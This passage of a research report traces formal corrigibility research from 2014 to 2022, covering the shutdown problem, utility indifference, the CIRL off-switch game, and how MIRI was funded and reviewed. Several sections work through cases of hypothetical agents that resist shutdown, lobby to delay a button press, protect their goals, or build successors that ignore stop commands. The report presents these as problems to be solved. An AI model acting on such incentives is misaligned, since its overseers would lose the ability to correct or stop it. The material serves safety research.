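# Funding, hiring and the decline of formal corrigibility research, 2018 to 2022

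## What formal corrigibility theory is and who paid for it before 2018

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct, modify or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Researchers in formal corrigibility theory express this property as a mathematical condition on an agent's goals or policy and try to prove which designs satisfy it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, formulated the problem in its present form in 2014 and 2015, but published little on it between 2018 and 2022. Few people ever worked on the theory and few donors paid for it, so a loss of either researchers or funding could have caused the decline.

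The difficulty starts with the standard model of a rational agent, the expected utility maximiser. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to stay switched on, because it can achieve more of the goal while it is running. The agent also has a reason to protect the goal from change, since a later version with different aims would stop pursuing it. By default, it will protect the goal even if the programmers made a mistake in writing it.

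MIRI released its paper on corrigibility on October 18, 2014, and *New paper* (2014) introduced corrigibility as a new problem area. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote the paper with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the version they took to a workshop in Austin the following January, sets at least four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even while it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

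They also explained why two easy fixes fail. If programmers add penalties for deception, an agent that still gains from misleading them will search for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. They thought it was already a mistake to build a system that runs such a search. Making the agent uncertain about its goal and letting it learn also fails, because the agent learns only how to satisfy the formula it was given and can't correct the formula itself. In their example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

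### The shutdown problem

To get something small enough for proofs, Soares and colleagues reduced corrigibility to a single button. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, N, is their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want; the shutdown one, S, rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine N and S so that the agent:

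1. shuts down if the programmers press the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it;
3. has no incentive to press it or to get someone else to press it;
4. has an incentive to build subordinate or successor agents only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursues N.

Researchers studied the shutdown button as a simplified problem, not as a design for real machines. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and they hoped that solving it would teach them something about other forms.

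The natural first attempt is to score outcomes by N if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does. Whether this works depends on how much S rewards shutting down, and the paper has a theorem for each way of getting the reward wrong. If the reward is too small, the agent will accept some loss to keep the button unpressed. If it is too large, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed, and might alarm the programmers into pressing it if it can't reach the button itself.

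### Utility indifference

Armstrong had already suggested a way to set the reward. In *Utility indifference* (2010) he imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. His method adjusts the utility of every world in which a chosen event happens, so that those worlds have the same average utility as the worlds in which it does not.

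The 2015 paper adapts this to the button. The agent receives N if nobody presses, and S plus a compensating term f if somebody does. For each first action *a*,

f(*a*) = E(N | not pressed, *a*) − E(S | pressed, *a*)

where E(N | not pressed, *a*) is the normal utility the agent expects after taking *a*, given that nobody presses the button, and the other term is the shutdown utility it expects given that somebody does.

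Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if the button stays unpressed and 2 if someone presses it. Without compensation, if it were sure someone would press the button, it would give up anything less than 8 units to prevent that. If the odds of a press are even, it expects 6 units, so blocking the button is worth 4. The compensating term adds 10 − 2 = 8 units when the button is pressed, so the agent expects 10 whatever the odds of a press. It then gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it.

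The agent still shuts down after a press because it gets the 8 units whatever it does next. Adding the same amount to every remaining option doesn't change their order, and S ranks shutting down highest. But the compensation has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent won a lottery and came to expect 50 units from carrying on, fixed compensation of 8 would leave it 40 units worse off after a press, giving it a strong motive to prevent one. f therefore depends on the agent's action and, in longer scenarios, on its whole history of actions and observations.

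The construction makes the agent obey the button and removes the simple incentives to cause or prevent a press, but the paper reports that it fails completely on successors, the systems the agent builds. Suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machinery (the setting is from the paper, but the figures are illustrative). Software that halts the machines on a shutdown command is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does, as in the example above. Software that ignores the command is slightly quicker to write, so it is worth 10.1 if nobody presses the button, but −100 if somebody does, because the machines keep going. The compensating term for the second option is 10.1 + 100 = 110.1, which raises its value in the pressed case to 10.1 as well. The agent therefore compares 10 with 10.1 and writes the software that ignores the command. The paper proves that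 the agent will make this trade for any gain, however small, even if it loses all ability to shut the machines down.

In a stranger failure, the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the compensating term sets the expected utility given a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, behaving as though arranging to be shut down after tails could prevent tails.

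Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin case. They were less hopeful about successors, where the problem seemed to be the balancing trick itself. They noted that Armstrong's own version avoided that failure but led the agent to act on what amount to false beliefs and to take bad gambles. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference. At the end of the 2015 paper, they suspected that no simple combination of N and S would work, and that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation, for which they had no replacement. Anyone funding the subject at that point was therefore supporting a search whose leading candidate had just been proved to fail by its own proponents.

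### Corrigibility in the 2014 agenda

On December 23, 2014, two months after the paper's first release, MIRI published the research programme that the paper belonged to, announcing it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The programme, later called agent foundations, consisted of mathematical research on reasoning, decision and goals in idealised agents. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divided it into three parts of very unequal size.

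Highly reliable agent design was the largest. It asked how to build an agent that dependably pursues any goal at all, and it had four topics:

- realistic world-models, for an agent that is itself a piece of the world it is learning about;
- decision theory, including what it means to ask what would happen if a deterministic program did something it will not do;
- logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not had time to prove or refute;
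- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason about successors more intelligent than itself.

Corrigibility came under error tolerance, together with the problem of giving an agent an incentive to have little impact on the world. The remaining part, value specification, was about how a system could learn what people want. Highly reliable agent design takes up about five pages of the document and error tolerance about one. MIRI's web page for the agenda lists six supporting papers. Four are on highly reliable agent design, and only one, *Corrigibility*, is on error tolerance.

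Corrigibility was only one part of agent foundations, and discussions of MIRI's funding often obscure what happened to it by treating the whole field as a single thing. An expert could find a theorem on logical uncertainty unimportant without having judged the shutdown problem. This distinction matters as early as 2016, when Open Philanthropy's advisers assessed MIRI through its work on logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, as MIRI (2016) reported. Similarly, a large budget for agent foundations does not show that any of the money was spent on corrigibility.

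The two lines of work were connected. In *2015 in review* (2016), MIRI described corrigibility as a "mid-level priority" for the year and said it had made only limited progress, less than it had expected. It suggested that the problem might be less tractable than it had thought, or might have to wait for advances in areas such as logical uncertainty. This is an early, mild sign of doubt among the researchers. In the same passage, MIRI said that recent results had made it more optimistic about corrigibility and that it planned to make error tolerance a larger focus.

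### The institutions and their money

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. The corrigibility paper credits MIRI in one line for supporting the research, so its funders were, in effect, MIRI's donors, who were mostly wealthy individuals. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), in the year before the paper appeared it received about $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP from the developer Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and $690,000 from other individuals and their employers' matching schemes. It received no grants that year except free advertising from Google. In 2014, when the paper and the agenda appeared, MIRI raised $1,237,557, according to its *2014 review* (2015).

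Open Philanthropy, later the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, did not yet directly support this work on any significant scale. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (*The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

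Open Philanthropy's money first reached the agenda indirectly. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with risks from AI, opened a $10 million grant programme with money from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because, as GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains, there were more good proposals than money to fund them. MIRI won $250,000 over three years for agent foundations. The project abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* lists better toy models of a corrigible agent as one example of the work to be funded. The sum was useful but small compared with MIRI's budget. For 2016, MIRI expected about $100,000 from grants under this programme towards a planned budget of roughly $1,825,000.

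The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, awarded a smaller grant, of $75,000, for corrigibility alone. It was for a postdoctoral researcher to work under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, together with Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI. The post was still vacant when MIRI announced the award in *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). The proposal, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, promised a theoretical framework and an engineering method for changing a running system's utility function without giving the system a reason to resist.

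Russell soon had a much larger base. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as MIRI noted in its newsletter. Laurent Orseau, a researcher at DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google, worked with Armstrong on a related problem, how to interrupt a learning agent safely. By then there were institutions outside MIRI that could support corrigibility research without relying on MIRI's donors.

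MIRI was not short of money when its corrigibility work first stalled. Thiel stopped giving in 2015, yet MIRI raised $1,584,109 that year, 28 per cent more than the year before, and its core research team grew from three people to six. This is only weak evidence against lack of funds as the reason for the poor year, because three of the four new researchers arrived in August or later and had little time to contribute.

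### Two explanations for the decline

According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022. MIRI invented the subject of corrigibility, so this total is hard to reconcile with the simplest funding explanation for the quiet years after 2018, which is that funders withdrew support and researchers left for better-funded work. Another possibility is that funders kept offering support, but on terms that drew researchers to other problems.

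The rival explanation is that researchers lost confidence first. They had seen utility indifference fail and had made little progress since. On this account, they turned to other work while there was still money to continue, and funders adjusted afterwards. The order of events can distinguish the two explanations. If funders caused the decline, grants should have shrunk or changed direction before researchers turned to other work. If researchers lost confidence first, there should be records of their doubts from when grants were still arriving.

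## The published record: how far output fell, and where

Whether corrigibility research declined depends on what one counts. The word "corrigibility" is a poor guide, because several formal papers on the subject barely use it and many forum discussions that do use it contain no mathematics. This report therefore counts public papers and substantial forum posts whose main result is a formal one about an agent's incentives around being shut down or modified. It lists each work under the year of its first release and counts papers that present the same design as one. Both the rule and the count are this report's own.

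*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three ways of stopping an agent from resisting shutdown. One is indifference, which Armstrong developed further in 2015 and again in 2017 with Xavier O'Rourke. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong applied it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and built versions of common algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions.

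Another way was to build an agent that acts as if nobody will ever modify it. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues at the Australian National University studied such agents in 2016. They also proved that an agent that foresees modification and judges the future by its present goals has an incentive to keep those goals.

Researchers at Berkeley proposed that an agent uncertain about what a person wants can treat the person's commands as information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*, released in late 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. With support from MIRI, Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument fails if the programmers have made a mistake.

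Different people wrote the later works. Holtman extended the indifference method in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and published more papers in 2020 and 2021. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt examined how different learning algorithms respond when somebody overrides their actions. The later works also include a 2018 forum post, which MIRI (2018) listed in a newsletter among new posts on alignment.

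| Year | Work | Institution | Confirmed funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility* | MIRI; Future of Humanity Institute | MIRI |
| 2015 | Armstrong, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* | Future of Humanity Institute | none confirmed |
| 2016 | Orseau and Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind; Future of Humanity Institute | none confirmed |
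| 2016 | Everitt, Filan and colleagues, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* | Australian National University | none confirmed |
| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* | University of California, Berkeley | none confirmed |
| 2017 | Carey, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | MIRI | MIRI |
| 2017 | Armstrong and O'Rourke, *"Indifference" Methods for Managing Agent Rewards* | Future of Humanity Institute | none confirmed |
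| 2018 | *Addressing Three Problems with Counterfactual Corrigibility* (forum post) | none confirmed | none confirmed |
| 2019 | Holtman, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* | independent | self-funded |
| 2019 | Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | Oregon State University; University of California, Berkeley | none confirmed |
| 2020 | Holtman, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* | independent | self-funded |
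| 2021 | Holtman, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* | independent | self-funded |
| 2021 | Langlois and Everitt, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* | DeepMind; University of Toronto | none confirmed |
| 2022 | none found | | |

Some of these choices are debatable. Turner's theorem is about keeping options open in general, and shutdown is only its best-known application, so a stricter rule would exclude it. His later papers on power-seeking extend the same result and do not have separate rows. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a theorem about modification but did not try to build a corrigible agent.

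*Should Robots Be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley, is not counted because it deals with orders of every kind. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from the same year, includes a small test environment with an off-switch, but it tests learning systems instead of proving theorems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists corrigibility as a research direction, but it is an agenda rather than a result.

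Forum posts are the least reliable part of the count because they are hard to search systematically and the line between a formal result and a sketch is a matter of judgment. The total of thirteen works is therefore best read as a minimum.

### MIRI and everyone else

The count includes seven works from the four years 2014 to 2017 and six from the five years 2018 to 2022, a fall from 1.75 a year to 1.2. MIRI accounts for almost all of the fall. It produced two of the first seven works and none of the last six, unless one of its staff wrote the 2018 post. Everyone else produced five works in the first period and six in the second, or 1.25 and 1.2 a year.

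So the field kept publishing when MIRI largely stopped, at least by number of papers. But the counts are so small that one overlooked MIRI paper would noticeably change the comparison. They also exclude anything MIRI wrote but kept private under the nondisclosure policy it announced in November 2018.

The field depended on very few people both before and after 2018. Armstrong was an author of four of the first seven works, and Holtman wrote three of the last six. The other three works from 2018 to 2022 came from three different groups, and one of those works was not mainly about corrigibility. The Future of Humanity Institute, which shared credit for the original paper, has no confirmed entry after 2017. A handful of authors each published a small number of results, most of them moved on, and few others took their place.

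MIRI's output therefore fell from two papers to none. The puzzle about the wider field, if there is one, is why it stayed so small. Two results are evidence against the explanation that nothing was left to find or that every attempt failed. Carey ended his paper by describing a problem he thought solvable, and Holtman claimed to have solved a version of the problem that the 2015 paper left open.

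### Carey: when an uncertain agent still resists

*The Off-Switch Game* offered a hopeful argument that a robot can have a reason to let its owner switch it off without being given a special rule to do so. Suppose the robot is trying to give her what she wants, but only she knows what that is. If she reaches for the switch, the robot learns that its plan is probably bad by her standards, which it is trying to meet. The argument belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

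Carey asked what happens if the programmers wrongly specify the set of things the human might want. In his simplest game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In nine cases out of ten, the robot has the correct formula. In the tenth, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead.

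The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. A faulty formula and θ = 1 coincide in 5 per cent of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the remaining cases, so she loses on average however she plays.

Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can press after the robot has started down the risky path but before it does any harm. The faulty robot still continues, because it expects to do better that way.

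The robot takes an order to shut down seriously, because it assumes that the human errs less than 1 per cent of the time. But it treats the order only as evidence about θ, and carrying on is better under either value of θ. It has no hypothesis on which its own formula is wrong. Its uncertainty makes it obedient only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers.

The obvious fix is to wire the robot to shut down when told to. The human can then recommend the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, shut it down. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, the faulty robot will take that route, and she again faces an expected loss.

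Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down fails too, because a working robot would also shut down to collect it and never do anything useful. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, in which the robot gets the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected once it reached the point where the button works. This succeeds if the robot loses even a little by avoiding the button, but fails if it gains a little, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else. He considered adjusting the reward continuously so that the robot stays exactly indifferent, but then its choice is often undefined.

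Milli and colleagues had proposed a different safeguard, in which a robot obeys for a trial period and then acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's choices well. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. It sees the human choose the good one every time and records a perfect prediction, but then performs the bad one for ever, so it will never shut down if shutting down is the good action.

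The theorems from Berkeley still hold when the robot's beliefs are set up correctly. But Carey objected that a shutdown button is for when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on everything else being right. He proposed a small module, simple enough to verify, that could override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its goals were badly wrong. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. So in 2017 MIRI was paying for corrigibility research that ended with a specific and apparently approachable next step, but the count includes no confirmed MIRI paper that takes that step.

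### Holtman: indifference extended

Holtman worked on the problem from outside the institutions that had started work on it. His author biography at the Center for Data Innovation describes him as an independent researcher and former systems architect in industrial research and development.

Holtman's running example is an agent that manages a car factory. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, the people it serves decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button. From then on, the agent loses 2 for each petrol car it builds. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman simulated an agent that plans perfectly and found that, without any correction, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. When each round of lobbying delayed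 the press by one and a half steps or more, the agent prevented the press for the whole run.

Holtman adds a payment at the moment of the press:

f = V(N) − V(S)

Here V(N) is the total future reward that an agent with the normal goal could expect from the state of the world at that moment, and V(S) is the same for an agent with the post-press goal. In the factory, this removes the lobbying completely. The agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the press and switches to electric cars.

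The formula looks almost the same as the 2015 compensating term, but that term used what the agent expected given that nobody pressed the button, which is why the agent in the coin example built its mechanical arm. V(N) starts from the actual state of the world. If the coin has landed tails, an agent with the normal goal can get nothing from that state, so the agent also gets nothing if it is shut down and has no reason to build the arm. Holtman later attributed the 2015 design's failure to using a conditional probability where a counterfactual was needed.

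Successor agents were the harder problem. In the 2015 model, the agent's utility function is outside the world, so nothing can damage it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, so the agent can change, lose or protect it. The agent then usually has an incentive to protect the function, including the part that makes it accept the button, because a successor with different goals would do worse by the agent's current goals.

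This does not address other machines the agent might build. In one simulation, it can add a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Both versions cost the same, and with f alone the agent is indifferent between them. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent with the post-press goal could not reach a minimum score, and the agent then builds the line that can stop. The penalty also makes the agent look after equipment it will need only after the press. Holtman adds this as a sixth requirement to those in the 2015 paper.

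He proves that the resulting agent behaves as intended in a large class of worlds, those where it always has a best action that leaves its reward function alone and where nothing reacts to which reward function it is running. In his example from outside that class, a creature offers the agent extra petrol cars for deleting f. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function, it takes an offer of 5,006 cars to make the agent accept. But if the penalty is too high, the agent might devote excessive resources to protection from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

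The corrected agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it will invest in a better petrol line one step before someone presses it, and never use the line. It will also press or disable the button if doing so increases production, so the designers have to make sure that interfering with the button lowers production.

Holtman's paper is weakest where the 2015 design failed, because its penalty doesn't catch every unstoppable sub-agent. A separate plant that makes only petrol engines never triggers the penalty, because the post-press goal counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman argues that an advanced agent will usually want sub-agents it can stop, since it can't be sure what it will need from them later, and he assumes that this is enough. His claim to meet all five original requirements rests partly on that assumption. The paper still clearly improves on the 2015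 paper's treatment of the button, and it improves on the treatment of successors despite this gap.

In 2020 Holtman published a more general design with simpler mathematics. He also described an agent that provably meets all the listed requirements but is still less corrigible than one would like. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presented a construction that he considered easier to understand.

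### How the work was received

On his forum profile, Holtman describes his research as self-funded. The statement is undated, so it is only indirect evidence about 2019, but it fits the rest of his career. If it also applies to the earlier papers, the only confirmed funding for any work in the count after 2017 was his own.

On February 16, 2021, Holtman posted a survey, *Disentangling Corrigibility: 2015–2021*. He found that people used the word for several different properties. The 2015 paper was mainly about not resisting correction, whereas Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had used the word in 2017 for something closer to active help, such as helping people work out what they want. An agent could have either property without the other. Holtman had given up trying to restore a single meaning and avoided the word in his own technical papers where he could. A search for "corrigibility"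 would therefore miss some of the formal work of these years and turn up plenty of informal discussion.

Holtman's survey received 22 points and 20 comments. Two more technical posts he published the next day received 8 points with no comments and 6 points with two. Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, replied to the survey that he had not seen Holtman's 2019 paper and would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. The paper had been public for about a year and a half. Lack of money can't easily explain why he had missed it, since it was free to read and dealt directly with a problem that MIRI had posed.

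Turner read the first few pages and had more specific objections. He wrote that nobody knew how to pick out an event such as "a person presses the button" inside the world model of an advanced learning system, and that indifference to a button was at best a small part of what made corrigibility interesting. Holtman answered that he had proved what the formal definitions covered and had not promised more. Turner's first objection is sound, though the paper explicitly assumes working sensors. The objection also applies to nearly every work in the count, including MIRI's.

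Holtman conceded that he could not entirely blame people for passing over a paper so full of dense mathematics. He also thought many had come to believe that MIRI had proved corrigibility impossible, when it had only proved that one approach failed. In a comment on a research contest, he wrote that "almost nobody" was working on the subject. Yet he considered the technical problem mostly solved and thought the remaining difficulty was getting companies to use the solutions. Few specialists seem to agree, and a later paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, finds no goals in the existing literature that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

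## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's research, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research at length and judged it unfavourably, but none of the work it examined was about corrigibility. Over the next four years it nevertheless gave MIRI larger and larger grants. The review's scope and the growing grants both make it harder to blame Open Philanthropy for the disappearance of MIRI's corrigibility papers.

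### The 2016 review

MIRI was hard to assess because it worked outside academia, on questions that often belonged to no established subfield. Open Philanthropy therefore asked it for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. To learn what an extra hire might contribute, it asked MIRI to favour newer staff. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was one of its own advisors. MIRI sent:

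- a method by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that lets a theorem-proving program reason about proofs in its own logic, as software might have to do if it checked a new version of itself before installing it;
- an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy that treats approximation algorithms in probabilistic terms;
- *Inductive Coherence*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them, so that claims known to exclude each other never have probabilities adding up to more than 1;
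- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a way of assigning such probabilities from observed patterns, so that a system that has seen many digits of π thinks a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3;
- logical induction, a more general method, then unpublished, that came out of attempts to combine the two approaches to mathematical claims.

All five papers belong to highly reliable agent design, and all but Fallenstein and Kumar's are about logical uncertainty. *Corrigibility* was unlikely to be chosen under the selection rules, because it first appeared in October 2014 and two of its three MIRI authors were the institute's co-founder and its executive director, Nate Soares. As far as the count in the previous section shows, MIRI had no newer formal paper on the subject to send. Open Philanthropy left out one other paper that MIRI suggested, which was about game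 theory rather than corrigibility. Soares thought it had at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review.

Four technical advisors took part: Christiano, then at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outside reviewers how novel and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of how systems reason when they cannot work out every consequence of what they know. He asked only the advisors whether the work would reduce the risks from AI.

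Logical induction had no outside review because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of the result and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked to its staff many times. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

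Open Philanthropy's advisors found most of the MIRI research they reviewed "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One advisor thought the paper about as promising as other safety research. Another admired its logic but was not excited by it as safety research, because they expected advanced AI to reason by heuristics instead of proving theorems. The advisors compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

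MIRI had expected criticism. Before the reviews, Soares told Beckstead that *Inductive Coherence* had a 20 per cent chance of getting a good outside review, and the same chance of the advisors thinking it important for AI risk. He later published these messages in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). He accepted most of the criticism, including one reviewer's complaint that the paper on unbounded delays added very little to existing knowledge. He thought his real disagreement with the advisors was about two larger questions. He thought it would be harder than they did to make very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first.

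The reviews are weaker evidence than they look, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed whether or not it had made real progress. MIRI later said that it had expected the advisors to discuss the technical details with it before judging, and that it was surprised by how much weight Open Philanthropy gave their reviews. But Open Philanthropy had no obviously better way to judge the research, and it had already talked to MIRI at length.

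In the correspondence, MIRI itself used the corrigibility problem as an example of useful research. In an email that Soares excerpted, Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety mainly meant getting clearer about the problems, and he gave the off switch as his example. People first joke that holding the off switch might be dangerous, then realise that utility indifference is an open problem. Later somebody solves it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works with real machine learning. Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original proposal had completely failed but was still a lot of progress compared with the joke.

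He also thought that the ideas that eventually mattered for safety would have very simple cores, and that difficult proofs were a sign that MIRI was still confused. A review that judges results by how hard they were to obtain will undervalue this kind of progress. The email from Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is also evidence that he still considered the shutdown problem open and worth solving in 2016.

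### The refusal and the smaller grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative, and some advisors thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) was developed within 20 years through deep learning.

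MIRI could have used much more money than it got. It was spending about $2 million a year, and Soares said he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI could spend $3–4 million a year and had two years of reserves. Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It instead awarded $500,000 for one year, mainly because of doubts about the research.

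Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money were not about the quality of its papers. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, since few people were qualified to judge the work and MIRI had studied the problem long before almost anyone else. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic advisor. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches, and it credited MIRI with drawing attention early to the problem of giving AI the right goals. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

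Open Philanthropy had trouble choosing the amount, and felt it could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on the sum that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to renew the grant once, but said it would probably stop after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. Good results from MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, announced in May 2016, might also persuade it to continue.

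### Dewey's estimate

Dewey set out his own view in a long essay in July 2017. He confined it to highly reliable agent design and tried to put a number on the chance that the research would help. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it, but none of these seemed to capture what MIRI believed. He fell back on a simpler argument:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene in some systems once these become capable enough.
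2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Designers therefore need to understand reasoning and decision deeply before they build such a system.

Dewey agreed that AI could be dangerous in this way and that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that better ones would help engineers. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was already close to what MIRI was looking for, yet he had found no case of anyone using such a complete description to explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. The descriptions might require too much computation to apply even approximately, or might have little in common with the way learned systems work. He put the chance that the research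 would apply to advanced AI at about 25 per cent.

He also thought more AI researchers would support the work if it were very promising. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities could explain their lack of interest. Something similar seemed to have happened in philosophy, where few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he believed it was a significant advance. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described MIRI's papers accurately, and he knew the advisors well enough to believe their objections were technical. Given these doubts, he thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build safe AI if they had little other safety research to rely on.

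In practice, other research would also be available. Dewey favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such a system would need only a vague understanding of people to recognise that its users would not approve of being killed, and it could ask them when it was unsure. Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that this sort of research was more promising than highly reliable agent design. If it succeeded, MIRI's theories would have little to add, so he lowered his credence to about 10 per cent, the figure he thought should guide decisions about grants.

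A one-in-ten chance of helping to avert a catastrophe can still be worth paying for, so Dewey weighed three further considerations:

- **Field-building value.** He expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. MIRI's research attracted few AI researchers, which counted against it.
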